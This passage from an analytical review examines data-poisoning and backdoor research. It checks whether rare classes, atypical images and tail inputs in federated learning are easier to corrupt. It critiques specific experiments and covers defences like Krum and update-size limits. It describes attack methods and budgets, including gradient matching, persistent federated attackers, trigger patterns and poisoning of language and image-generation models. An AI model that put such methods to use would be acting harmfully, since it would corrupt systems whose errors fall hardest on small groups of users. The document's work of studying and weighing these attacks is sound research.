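But the reported accuracy does not match the attack's success rate. Dahme reports that the clean model misclassified approximately 0% of trucks as cars. If it classified nearly all trucks correctly, the attack should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points (95.7% of the 2.7% of recordings that were trucks). The success rates fit a test set with 39 trucks, or about 1,440 recordings in total. To offset the loss, the poisoned model would have had to correctly classify about 37 other recordings that the clean model got wrong. Dahme attributes the lack of a drop to normal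 variation between training runs, but that would not explain why accuracy stayed the same to a tenth of a percentage point.

A more likely explanation is that the clean model already missed many trucks. A model that called everything a car would be right 84.4% of the time, only 3.2 points less often than the clean model. If the clean model got all the cars right, it recognised only about a fifth of the other vehicles. Recognising every truck would account for 2.7 of those 3.2 points, leaving 0.5 points for trams, buses, motorcycles and bicycles. The model could have recognised more of these vehicles only if it got some cars wrong.

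In *Long-Range Traffic Monitoring Based on Pulse-Compression Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (2023), an unpoisoned classifier with 97.7% accuracy misclassified 4 of 28 trucks as cars, but it misclassified only 2 of 453 cars. The four trucks were very light and had weak signals. The data and sensors were different, but the result makes a truck-to-car error rate of zero look doubtful for a model with 87.6% accuracy.

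Dahme's other results support the same conclusion. Relabelling 96 trucks instead of 48 did not raise the success rate, as we would expect if the model called most trucks cars anyway. At the highest dose, Dahme reports relabelling 192 trucks, more than the roughly 182 in the training set. If that run relabelled all of them, the model had no examples labelled "truck" to learn from and should have got every test truck wrong. Yet overall accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, to 86.4%. In that case, unless accuracy on other vehicles improved, the clean model recognised at most about 44% of trucks.

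The reported baseline could still be correct if the clean model mistook most trucks for something other than cars, such as buses. The attack would then have worked as reported, but mostly by replacing one wrong answer with another, so it would have done little to reduce accuracy. Publishing the clean model's accuracy on trucks would show whether this happened.

In a second experiment, Dahme added a small patch to the spectrograms (images of the sound) of the 48 relabelled trucks. The model called 94.87% of test trucks cars, whether or not they had the patch. Dahme concludes that a backdoor aimed at a rare class turns into plain label flipping because too few clean examples remain. But as in the first experiment, a clean model that already called most trucks cars would give the same result.

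### How visible the loss of a class is

Dahme also argues that attacks on rare classes are hard to notice, and this argument holds whatever happened to the trucks. With no collateral damage, the fall in overall accuracy is the class's share of the test data times the target damage, which cannot exceed the clean model's accuracy on the class. Therefore:

Fall in overall accuracy ≤ class's share × clean model's accuracy on the class ≤ class's share

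If poisoning makes a model misclassify every example of a class with 2.7% of the data, overall accuracy falls by at most 2.7 points. If the clean model classified only 40% of the class correctly, the drop is at most 1.1 points. An attack on a class that the model has learned badly is harder to notice, but it also can't reduce accuracy as much.

The bound doesn't measure how easy the attack is, because it doesn't depend on the number of poisoned examples. It would be the same whether destroying the class took one relabelled truck or all 182. Dahme writes that the bound holds for any attack method, but an attack that also harms other classes can do more damage than the bound allows.

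The bound also depends on how common the class is in the test data, not in the training data. In the most unbalanced MNIST experiment in *RPP*, each rare digit made up about 0.5% of the training images but about 10% of the balanced test set. Misclassifying every test image of one of those digits could lower measured accuracy by about 10 points, which the model's owner would probably notice.

Even a loss of 2.6 points in overall accuracy might be noticeable. With about 1,440 test recordings and an accuracy of 87.6%, the standard error from sampling is about 0.9 points, so the loss would be around three times that. But a class with 0.5% of the data could be misclassified entirely without the drop in overall accuracy standing out from the noise. Dahme recommends checking each class separately, and 39 test trucks would be enough to reveal a collapse from high accuracy to almost none. For a camera-trap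 species with fewer than 20 pictures, the same split would leave only two or three for testing.

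## Experiments on typical and atypical single examples

An attacker can try to make a model give a single photograph a chosen wrong label by slightly altering some of the training images while leaving their correct labels unchanged. A single target has no group size to count, so researchers instead test whether an image that is hard for a model to classify is also easier to poison.

*Witches' Brew* (2020) introduced gradient matching, in which the attacker alters images so that their combined effect on the network during training is similar to that of the target image with the wrong label. The changes are too small for a person to notice. The attack succeeds only if the retrained network gives the target the specific wrong label the attacker chose.

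### What average success rates hide

Researchers usually report the average success over a few random targets. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024), for example, averages over ten random pairs of target and wrong label. But some targets are much easier to attack than others. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), altering one of 1,800 training images was enough to change the model's answer for 57% of 591 test images. Altering two was enough for 77%, and altering ten for all but one. In *MetaPoison* (2020), success varied widely across 20 aeroplanes, even though every attack used altered pictures of frogs.

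Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured this variation on a larger scale. They attacked 100 aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 with gradient matching, trying all nine wrong labels on each and repeating every attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked all eight times and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

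To predict which images would resist, they trained clean networks and recorded how consistently these classified each test image. They call the resulting score ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA:

EPA = (1 ÷ MN) × Σₘ Σₙ 1[fₘₙ(x) = y]

Here fₘₙ is the network from training run m after n passes through the data, and the bracket equals 1 if that network gives image x its true label y and 0 otherwise. EPA is the share of correct predictions across all runs and passes. With 100 runs of 40 passes, each CIFAR-10 score is an average over 4,000 predictions. An image scores close to 1 if networks classify it correctly early in training and continue to do so.

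For the main experiment, Xu and colleagues took the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring test images in each of the ten classes. They attacked each image eight times for each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 72,000 runs. Each run used 500 altered images, or 1% of the training set. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the highest-scoring aeroplanes and 93.83% on the lowest-scoring ones. It also succeeded less often on high-scoring images in the other classes.

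In some classes, including dogs, the gap was small at this budget because nearly every attack worked. The researchers therefore repeated the attack on dogs with fewer altered images. The table gives the success rates, which are consistent with ten dogs in each row and eight attempts on each dog.

| Altered images | 500 (1%) | 375 (0.75%) | 250 (0.5%) | 125 (0.25%) | 50 (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
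| Highest EPA | 96.3% | 96.3% | 73.8% | 58.8% | 26.3% |
| Lowest EPA | 98.8% | 100% | 96.3% | 95.0% | 66.2% |

The gap grew from 2.5 points at a 1% budget to 40 points at 0.1%. In another test with ten target images of each kind, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on low-scoring targets with 50 altered images, and 72.5% of the time on high-scoring targets with 2,500, fifty times as many.

These comparisons use a fixed budget. Using a fixed ratio would require counting the clean training images that resemble each target, which the study did not do. Comparing overall accuracy means little here because one image is 0.01% of the test set.

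Comparing the extremes also makes EPA look like a better predictor than it is for ordinary images. When Xu and colleagues drew 200 aeroplanes at random, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.144. That accounts for about 2% of the variation and, with 200 images, is barely distinguishable from zero. For a second attack, Bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.511, or about 26% of the variation. The result for gradient matching may be weak partly because more than half of its attacks always succeed, which leaves little variation for EPA to explain.

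The choice of wrong label also affects how often attacks succeed. Attacks on ships succeeded 67% of the time with the hardest wrong label and 93% with the easiest. EPA does not reflect this difference, so the researchers added two measures that depend on the wrong label. One is the smallest single step in the network's parameters that gives the target the wrong label. The other estimates the minimum poison needed to reach the network produced by that step, using the reachability theorem of Lu and colleagues. Each measure ranked the hardest and easiest wrong labels correctly for eight of the ten classes, although the differences were small compared with the spread between images.

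### Targets that the clean model already gets wrong

A low EPA can mean that networks misclassify an image even without poison. One car in the study had an EPA of 0.0275, so the clean networks almost never classified it correctly. The attack on it succeeded in 71 of 72 runs, compared with 16 of 72 for a car with an EPA of 0.9988.

This creates two problems. First, some attacks may count as successes even though the clean network already gives the label the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 such cases from the 9,000 pairs of image and label before comparing wrong labels, but they don't describe doing so for their other comparisons. (Each network gives one answer per image, so a total above 1,000 for 1,000 images must combine the answers of several clean networks.) These cases cannot explain the gap between the aeroplanes, because the clean network's answer in any one run can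 match at most one of the nine wrong labels. Even if it always did so for the low-scoring aeroplanes, the attack would still have succeeded about 93% of the time with the other eight.

The second problem is more serious for the question of which images poisoning harms, because replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy. The clean model got only 82.66% of cats right, which leaves about 173 errors among 1,000 test images, so it probably misclassified nearly all of the 50 lowest-scoring cats even without poisoning. Attacks on such images therefore cause almost no target damage, while a 47% success rate on reliably recognised aeroplanes lowers accuracy on them by about 47 points.

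Two further experiments avoid most of this difficulty. In one, the attacker tried to make the network label aeroplanes as "bird". The clean network, once trained, classified every target image correctly with high confidence. The attack succeeded 46.8% of the time for images with an average EPA of 0.996 and 90.5% of the time for those with an average of 0.925. Vulnerability therefore differs even among images that a trained model appears to have learned equally well. Xu and colleagues conclude that final confidence predicts vulnerability poorly, but this experiment can't show that, because they chose images on which the network's confidence hardly varied.

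The other experiment kept most of a pretrained network fixed and trained only its last layer. Every clean run classified all the target images correctly by the end of training. An attack called feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the high-scoring images and 28.4% of the low-scoring ones. Another attack, Bullseye polytope, succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%. Each success turned a right answer into a wrong one, so this is better evidence of harm than the headline result.

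### The contrary result on TinyImageNet

The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. The researchers chose images with high, medium and low EPA from one class and attacked them with 50 altered images. The table gives the success rates for two wrong labels, A and B.

| EPA | Gradient matching, A | Gradient matching, B | Bullseye polytope, A | Bullseye polytope, B |
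|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 65.6% | 78.1% | 71.9% | 59.4% |
| Middle | 84.4% | 93.8% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Lowest | 25.0% | 53.1% | 34.4% | 75.0% |

In three of the table's four columns, the images that networks classified least consistently were the hardest to poison. But the sample is tiny. All the rates are multiples of 1/32, and together with the reported spreads they are consistent with four images per group, each attacked eight times. The table shows that the CIFAR-10 pattern is not universal, but it doesn't establish the reverse pattern.

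Xu and colleagues attribute the failure largely to underfitting. They argue that with only 500 images per class, the network learns poorly and its predictions during training become too erratic for EPA to be very informative. They also suggest that the greater variety of classes makes the predictions less stable. They tested neither explanation. Doing so would have required changing the number of images per class or the number of classes while keeping everything else the same.

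The last-layer experiment still found a large gap with only 250 images per class, so small classes do not always remove the pattern. However, the fixed layers in that experiment had already been trained on another dataset. The change of network alone is also an unlikely cause, because a similar network, VGG-13, showed the usual pattern on CIFAR-10. But the TinyImageNet scores were less precise, because they came from 8 training runs instead of 100.

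Another possible explanation is the number of classes, since an attack succeeds only if the network predicts the wrong label the attacker chose. A CIFAR-10 image has only nine possible wrong labels, but a TinyImageNet image has 199, so a confusing image could be close to several wrong labels and still be far from the chosen one. Trying many more wrong labels for each image would test this.

### Whether atypical images are rare

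*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) notes that every class in CIFAR-10 has the same number of images. The low-scoring aeroplanes therefore do not come from a rare class. They may be a rare kind of aeroplane, but they may also be blurred, resemble birds or have the wrong label. EPA measures how difficult an image is, so it cannot distinguish between these causes.

The terminology varies between papers. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) defines atypical examples as rare but valid ones, which makes rarity part of the definition. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) measures rarity and difficulty separately. Rarity is how often a pattern occurs in the data, and difficulty is how large an error a particular model makes on it. By that definition, EPA falls under difficulty.

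Rarity makes images harder to learn. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of 20 classes from CIFAR-100. Each class contained five kinds of image, with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 examples. They made 20 random versions, varying which kinds were rare so that rarity would not coincide with inherent difficulty. Networks took longer to classify the rarer kinds reliably. This is good reason to expect rare images to have a low EPA, though the experiment scored training images and EPA is measured on test images.

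Slow learning is weak evidence that an image is rare, because images can be slow to learn for other reasons. When Maini and colleagues combined handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, networks learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled images. They also tested a score very similar to EPA, the number of passes in which a network classifies a training image correctly. On CIFAR-10 with 10% false labels, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a lower score than a correctly labelled one about 90% of the time. A low score may therefore indicate a bad label rather than a rare image.

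*A Tale Of Two Long Tails* describes the same confusion. By the end of ordinary training, networks had similarly low confidence on rare and mislabelled images, and telling them apart required adding altered copies of the images to training. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, a study on self-driving cars, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) looked for objects on which five separately trained detectors disagreed. They found both unusual vehicles and ordinary ones that were far away or mostly hidden. To find the rare vehicles, they had to filter out objects that were distant or had few sensor readings.

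Memorisation scores do not settle the matter either. Feldman and Zhang found thousands of memorised images in CIFAR-100, where all classes are equally common. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* reports scores for the digit 9 in a dataset where it was the rarest digit. Each score measured how much a network's loss on an example rose when that example was left out of training. The scores averaged 2.41, with a standard deviation of 7.54 and a maximum of 80.38, so networks memorised a few of these examples far more than the rest. The experiment has no scores for common digits, so it does not show how much of the average was due to rarity.

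For poisoning, counting the training images that a prediction depends on may be more useful. *Datamodels* (2022) estimates this number for 300 random CIFAR-10 test images by searching for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify the test image. Removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough for about half of the test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. Mislabelling training images was more effective than removing them. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 training images, chosen separately for each test image, was enough to change the prediction.

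So within equally common classes, some predictions depend on hundreds of training images and others on a few dozen. This resembles the difference between common and rare groups more closely than EPA does. But a prediction can also be fragile because the image lies near the border between two classes, even if the training set contains many similar images. Similarly, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, found that in simple text classifiers, the number of examples that must be removed to change a prediction was correlated with the model's confidence but gave additional information.

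To separate rarity from difficulty, researchers could make the same kind of image common in some training sets and rare in others, as Maini and colleagues did, and then attack the same test images with the same budget. None of these studies did both. The CIFAR-10 results support the claim that poisoning often works better on images that a model learns less consistently. They support the same claim about rare images only to the extent that rarity made those images hard to learn.

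### Attacking similar images together

When an attacker has several targets, their similarity to each other can also affect the attack's success. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching on sets of 30 images and found that it worked nearly twice as often on clustered targets as on random ones, but a few very successful attacks produced this difference. The best attack on a cluster misled the model about 95.1% of its targets, compared with 30.0% for the best attack on a random set. The ten best attacks of each kind averaged 26.4% on clusters and 11.4% on random sets. The remaining 14 of each kind averaged about 4%, so most clusters were no easier to attack than random sets.

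They found something similar when they altered a single training image to attack 30 pictures of dogs at once. In the five most successful attacks on clustered pictures, an average of 60% were misclassified, against 24% in the five most successful attacks on random pictures. Neither experiment compared large clusters with small ones, so they show an effect of similarity but don't test whether rarity has one.

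Rare targets that resemble each other could still be more exposed than those that don't. One attack could affect everyone in a small group whose photographs a model represents similarly. Images that are each unusual in a different way have less in common, so an attacker might need a separate set of altered images for each, even if each one is easy to poison alone.

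## Experiments in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to randomly selected devices. Each device trains the model briefly on its own examples and returns the changes, and the server adds the average change to the shared model. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) name Google's phone keyboard and Apple's Siri as systems that use this method.

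If participant i holds nᵢ of the N examples in a round, and its training turns the model's parameters from w into wᵢ, then:

New w = w + Σᵢ (nᵢ ÷ N)(wᵢ − w)

An attacker who controls a device can train on mislabelled examples, which is ordinary data poisoning, or send the server changes that no honest training would produce. The attacker usually takes part in only some rounds, so a planted error has to persist through the honest training that follows.

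The clearest mechanism for a difference between rare and common targets is correction by honest participants. Almost every honest participant holds correctly labelled examples that help correct an error on common inputs, but few hold examples that would correct an error on rare ones. If a share h of devices hold such examples, the chance that a round with m honest participants includes at least one of these devices is 1 − (1 − h)ᵐ. With 30 honest participants, this is practically certain when h is 50%, but the chance is only 3% when h is 0.1%, so a correction arrives about once in 34 rounds.

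A simplified calculation shows what follows. Let E be the share of target inputs that the model gets wrong. In each round, honest participants remove a fraction c of the error and the attacker adds an amount a:

New E = (1 − c)E + a

Suppose an attacker adds one percentage point of error per round. If honest participants remove half the error each round, it never exceeds 2 points, and it halves every round once the attacker leaves. If they remove only 0.1% each round, the error passes 50 points after 52 rounds, and 82% of it remains 200 rounds after the attacker leaves. Real networks are less regular, but experiments have found both patterns.

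### Edge cases

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) attacked edge cases, which they formally define as labelled examples whose inputs each have a probability of at most p in the data, for some small p above zero. They excluded inputs with zero probability because those are easier to detect. In practice, they chose natural inputs that were missing from the original datasets.

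| Task | Devices | Edge cases | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | people in traditional Cretan dress | an unrelated class |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
| Next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 | sentences about Athens | an unflattering word |

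The attacks worked when the attacker controlled 0.5% to 1% of all devices. On CIFAR-10, that is one or two devices out of 200. With ten participants in each round, the attacker took part about once every 20 rounds with one device, or once every 10 with two. Less frequent attacks took longer but still worked if training continued long enough.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of edge cases that honest participants held, with correct labels, from none to half to 90%. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as this share grew, though it was still fairly strong at one half. This supports the idea that honest participants correct errors when they have suitable examples. But the image experiments do not isolate the effect of rarity, because they split a fixed set of images between the attacker and honest participants. As honest participants received more images, the attacker had fewer to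 poison, so the ratio of poisoned to correctly labeled edge cases fell from infinity to 1 and then to about 0.11.

The Reddit version comes closer. Wang and colleagues spread 40,000 or 72,000 copies of a sentence with a favourable ending among the 80,000 devices, and do not report a matching reduction in the attacker's 100 copies with an unfavourable ending. Only ten devices took part in each round, and the attacker was one of them in every tenth round. Over ten rounds, the model would therefore train on about 50 favourable copies in the first case and 90 in the second, against 100 unfavourable ones. In federated learning, the relevant ratio depends on how often each device takes part as well as on how many examples exist.

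### Typical and tail targets compared

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison. It reused the church-record sevens and the Southwest planes as tail targets and added two typical targets. Each round had 30 participants in the digit task and 40 in the photograph task.

| | Digits, typical | Digits, tail | Photographs, typical | Photographs, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
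| Target | ordinary sevens, called "1" | church-record sevens, called "1" | green cars, called "bird" | Southwest planes, called "truck" |
| Attacker's images | 310 | 660 | 30 | 784 |
| After one oversized update | almost gone in a few rounds | lasted at least 200 rounds | almost gone in a few rounds | lasted much longer |
| One attacker in every round, update size limited | below 10% success | 50% success after 75 rounds | below 10% success | 50% success after 500 rounds |

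In the single-update attack, the attacker multiplied its changes by 30 or 100 to cancel out the averaging. A server can prevent this by limiting the overall size of each update. Lycklama and colleagues set the limit at 1.5 times the median update size in each round, which did not slow ordinary learning. Their system also lets the server check each device's update against the limit without decrypting it.

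With the limit in place, a single malicious update failed against both kinds of target. An attacker who took part in every round still succeeded against rare targets, because small changes accumulated when nobody reversed them. Attackers who only mislabelled their data and otherwise followed the rules came within 50% of the success of those who also manipulated their updates.

Attacks on typical targets could also succeed, but they took more attackers than attacks on rare targets, for which one attacker in each round was enough. On digits, two attackers among the 30 participants had almost no success, while eight succeeded more than half the time. On photographs, two attackers among 40 participants had little success, while 20 succeeded more than half the time.

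This comparison uses a fixed budget and shows a large difference, but it is not perfectly controlled. The tail attackers had more distinct images than the attackers with typical targets, about twice as many on digits and 26 times as many on photographs. The 784 planes were 196 photographs, each in four orientations. Lycklama and colleagues list a single number of poisoned images per training batch for each task, so the tail attackers probably did not train on more poison in total, but the greater variety could help an error spread to new members of a group. The photograph result for typical targets also rests on only three test cars, each in 200 altered versions.

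CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, so the ratio of poisoned to clean examples is undefined. The experiment therefore cannot show how a group with 100 clean examples would fare compared with one with 20,000 at the same ratio. The tail attacks would barely change overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues say that such failures would be infrequent and would mainly affect small groups of users.

### Protection from similar examples

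Green cars are an odd choice of common target because they may be a rare group within a common class, like the brown doves among white ones. The attack used 30 pictures of green cars, whereas CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of cars. The honest participants who corrected the error may have done so mostly with pictures of cars in other colours.

An experiment in *Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) supports this explanation. The attacker used seven pictures of cars in front of striped walls to make a model that classified such cars as birds, then replaced the shared model with it. Dai and Li kept this attack the same and varied only the data of the honest participants who trained the model afterwards. The error lasted much longer when these participants had no images of other cars, and faded sooner when they had no images of birds. Removing any other kind of image made almost no difference.

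This is the cleanest test of the correction mechanism because the poison stayed constant. It shows that the rest of a class can protect a rare group within it, so the group's own size may matter less than how many similar, correctly labelled examples honest participants hold. A rare class lacks these additional examples. The result for birds suggests that rare classes have another disadvantage, because when an attacker relabels their examples as a common class, honest examples of that common class may help the error persist.

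It is less clear why ordinary planes did not protect the Southwest ones. Wang and colleagues collected the Southwest photographs from an internet search and shrank them to the size of CIFAR-10 images, so a network might distinguish them from ordinary CIFAR-10 planes by style as well as by the airline's colours. Some of the poisoning's persistence could therefore come from the source of the images rather than the rarity of the planes.

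Lycklama and colleagues tested an extreme case, using images of random noise as targets. After a single attacker update of unrestricted size, the model continued to assign the false labels for many rounds. When update sizes were limited, a persistent attacker got the model to memorise the noise almost perfectly in under 100 rounds. This fits the theory that models have to memorise rare examples, although misclassifying noise does no practical harm.

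### Rare phrases and crowded datasets

Experiments on text support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Zhang and colleagues poisoned a model that predicts the next word in Reddit text so that it gave offensive endings to three sets of phrases. They measured each error's lifespan, the number of training rounds after the attacker left before the attack's success rate fell below 50%. They describe the words in the first two sets as very common, while the third includes a rarer phrase about roads in Athens. The table gives lifespans for a standard attack.

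| Rounds with an attacker | People from certain places | People of certain skin colours | Roads in certain places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 17 | 18 |
| 60 | 18 | 25 | 63 |
| 80 | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 100 | 55 | 108 | 159 |

The set with the rarer phrase lasted longest every time, but after 40 rounds of attack it led by only one round. The classification is also debatable, because the first set, which faded fastest, includes a phrase about people in Athens that is almost the same as one Wang and colleagues had used as an edge case.

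In a second test, Zhang and colleagues shortened the skin-colour phrases from three words to two and then to one. A single word occurs at least as often as any phrase containing it, so each step made the trigger more common. The lifespan fell from 78 rounds to 54 and then 32. However, with a shorter trigger, the model also has to produce more of the planted sentence itself, which may be harder to learn.

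Zhang and colleagues' image experiments allow a rough check on how the number of correctly labelled examples affects how long poisoning lasts. They mislabelled one class as another in both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided among 1,000 devices with ten participants per round. A round would contain about 50 correctly labelled images of the attacked class in CIFAR-10 but about five in CIFAR-100. The error lasted 116 rounds in CIFAR-10 and 943 in CIFAR-100, even though the attacker took part in fewer rounds with CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to each honest device having less data with which to erase the error. Other differences may also have contributed, such as the models' accuracy when the attack began, which was 40% for CIFAR-100 and 67.5% for CIFAR-10.

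Model size mattered too. Errors faded much more slowly in GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters, than in a smaller, older type of network. Wang and colleagues likewise found edge-case attacks easier on wider versions of the same image network. Both results agree with *Fragile Giants*, in which Gupta and colleagues found that poisoning at α = 2 did more damage on average to the largest models than to the smallest.

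### Triggers as artificial rare groups

Lycklama and colleagues reasoned that if rarity makes a target vulnerable, an attacker should be able to create that rarity. They added a small pixel pattern to the typical targets that had resisted the persistent attacker, and kept the limit on update size. The attack's success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on photographs. Although sevens are common, no honest participant's data contains sevens with that pattern, so nothing in later training contradicts the false label.

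This suggests that backdoor triggers in general may work by moving common inputs into a new, rare group for which only the attacker supplies labels. If so, backdoor attacks on common classes are also attacks on rare examples, and their success is weak evidence about how well common inputs resist poisoning without a trigger.

The attack may instead succeed because a fixed pattern is an easy feature to learn, which the experiment does not rule out. Giving honest participants correctly labelled images with the same pattern would distinguish these explanations, because the attack should then fail if it depends on the pattern being rare.

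Results from Dai and Li suggest that how long a planted error lasts depends on how easy the feature is to learn, as well as how rare it is. They compared a fixed pixel pattern with patterns whose corner pixels moved from image to image. The more the pixels moved, the sooner the planted behaviour faded, even though honest participants had presumably seen none of the patterns. Natural features behaved similarly. With Dai and Li's own method, an error about cars in front of striped walls lasted 1,106 rounds and one about cars with racing stripes lasted 264, although both features are rare. They attribute this difference to the racing stripes varying more in colour and position than the walls do.

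A trigger does not have to look unusual. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used sunglasses as the trigger in a model that recognises hair colour, and achieved high success rates when the attacker controlled 10% to 20% of participants. Honest participants may well have had correctly labelled pictures of people in sunglasses. However, an image-editing model added the sunglasses to both the attackers' training images and the test images, so the network could also have learned to recognise traces of the editing.

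### Attacks designed to last

Newer attacks reduce the protection of common inputs. Zhang and colleagues designed one that mainly changes the parameters that honest training leaves alone. With 80 rounds of attack, it made the error about people from certain places last as many as 197 rounds instead of 44, which is longer than the 124 rounds that the error about roads lasted under the standard attack. The new attack also extended the error about roads, which used the rarer phrase, to 302 rounds, so a difference remained.

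Lycklama and colleagues tested this attack and two others on typical targets. A tight enough limit on update size still stopped all three, but with a looser limit they succeeded to varying degrees.

Larger groups of attackers can also overwhelm the correction mechanism. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), attackers controlled 10%, 15% or 25% of devices training on TinyImageNet. At 15% and 25%, the attack's success rate quickly reached nearly 100%, and honest updates did not lower it. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for such attacks, found hidden failures in recent defences, especially when devices took part in a realistic pattern, though older defences were still sufficient under some conditions. These papers were not designed to compare rare targets with common ones, so the evidence from 2020 and 2021 is still the most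 direct.

That evidence depends on an attacker who takes part in training repeatedly. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to control more than 1% of devices to be selected consistently, which means hundreds of thousands of devices in the largest systems. They therefore consider persistent attacks on the tail a lesser concern in practice. Wang and colleagues needed only 0.5% of devices, but their system had 200 devices, so that was a single one. The same share of ten million devices would be 50,000.

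The results may not carry over to central training either. When a developer trains on one fixed dataset, the poison stays in the data throughout training, and each pass normally includes every correct example of a rare group. The outcome depends on how the correct and false examples compare within that dataset, rather than on whether a participant who can correct the error takes part. The closest parallel in central training is a model that learns an error in one stage and is then trained further on clean data. If the clean data contains few examples of the rare group, the error might survive because little in the later training would correct it.

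### Filters that exclude honest participants

Some servers try to discard suspicious updates. A method called Krum keeps only the update closest to the others, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. But an honest participant with unusual data also sends an unusual update, which these methods may discard too.

Wang and colleagues tested this by dividing the Southwest planes between an attacker and ten honest devices. Krum never selected an update from any of these eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of the ten honest devices took part in the same round.

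In another experiment, the researchers gave one honest device 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from a different carrier, WOW Airlines. Krum kept the model from learning the attacker's error about Southwest planes, but it also rejected the honest device, and the model then did poorly on WOW planes. Without Krum, the model learned from both the honest device and the attacker. Adding random noise to the averaged model also weakened the attack, but as the noise increased, accuracy fell more on Southwest planes than on the ordinary test images.

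A defence against poisoning can also stop a model from learning a rare class. In *A Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on Long-Tailed Data* (2023), only one participant in ten had any handwritten zeros, and it had a tenth as many of them as of other digits. A malicious participant supplied zeros with false labels. The Multi-Krum defence discarded both participants' updates, so the model did not learn to recognise zeros. Plain averaging also failed, because it included the malicious participant's update.

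Judging participants by accuracy can fail to separate attackers from honest participants with skewed data because, as *RAB²-DEF* (2024) points out, both can lower the model's measured performance. The paper proposes comparing explanations of the models' predictions instead.

Limiting the size of updates is gentler than filtering on honest participants with unusual data, because they can shrink their updates and still contribute. But the limit also lets a persistent attacker teach the model false labels for rare examples. Lycklama and colleagues doubt that any such limit could prevent this without also stopping the model from learning rare examples. Filtering does not reliably prevent these attacks either. When Wang and colleagues let attackers adjust their updates to resemble honest ones, the attacks got past a filter called Krum. Krum sometimes made the attacks stronger by choosing the attacker's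 update and ignoring all the honest ones.

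## Experiments and field evidence on generative models

For models that generate text or images, rarity depends on how often a word, entity, fact or visual concept appears in the training data. These counts can differ a lot for the same subject. For example, many web pages mention the poet Dante, but far fewer give his birthplace.

How often a fact appears in the training data affects how much correct material an attacker has to outweigh and how well a model learns the fact without poisoning.

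### How well models know rare facts

Language models answer questions about rare facts less accurately. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each question from a trivia dataset, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right with around ten such documents and more than 55% with 10,000. The counts are rough because only a third of the documents in a sample of 300 contained enough information to answer the question.

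People who could read the source text did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that rare questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of frequency directly by sampling 100 questions at each level of frequency, deleting all the relevant documents (about 30% of the training set) and training a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions that had had few, because the original model got most of those wrong anyway.

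The same limit applies to poisoning, because an attack cannot lower accuracy on examples the clean model already gets wrong. It can still change a wrong answer to the one the attacker wants.

The models in that study are now old, but later studies have found the same pattern. *CoLoTa* (2025) lists several, including one on computer code. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) still write that training tends to lose or distort rare knowledge.

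### Concept sparsity in image generators

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argued in *Nightshade* that the number of false pictures needed to poison a text-to-image model depends on how many training pictures show the targeted subject or similar things, rather than on the size of the whole dataset. An attacker who wants to spoil a model's pictures of dogs only has to outweigh the training pictures of dogs and similar things. A common assumption had been that poisoning would take millions of false pictures, because models such as Stable Diffusion train on hundreds of millions of captioned ones.

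"Concept sparsity" refers to the small number of images per concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of nouns each appear in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of them. Even "dog" appears in only about 0.1%. By this standard, nearly every concept is rare. This explains why an attack can work with few poisoned images, but it does not show that poisoning harms rarer concepts more.

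Shan and colleagues first tried a simple attack that pairs captions about one concept with pictures of another. They trained a model from scratch on a million images, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each of 121 target concepts. After they added 500 mismatched images, 77% of the pictures the model generated for the target concept showed something else, according to an automatic classifier. With 1,000 mismatched images, 92% did. The ratios of mismatched to clean images were about 0.22 and 0.44, so the attack worked even though clean images outnumbered mismatched ones.

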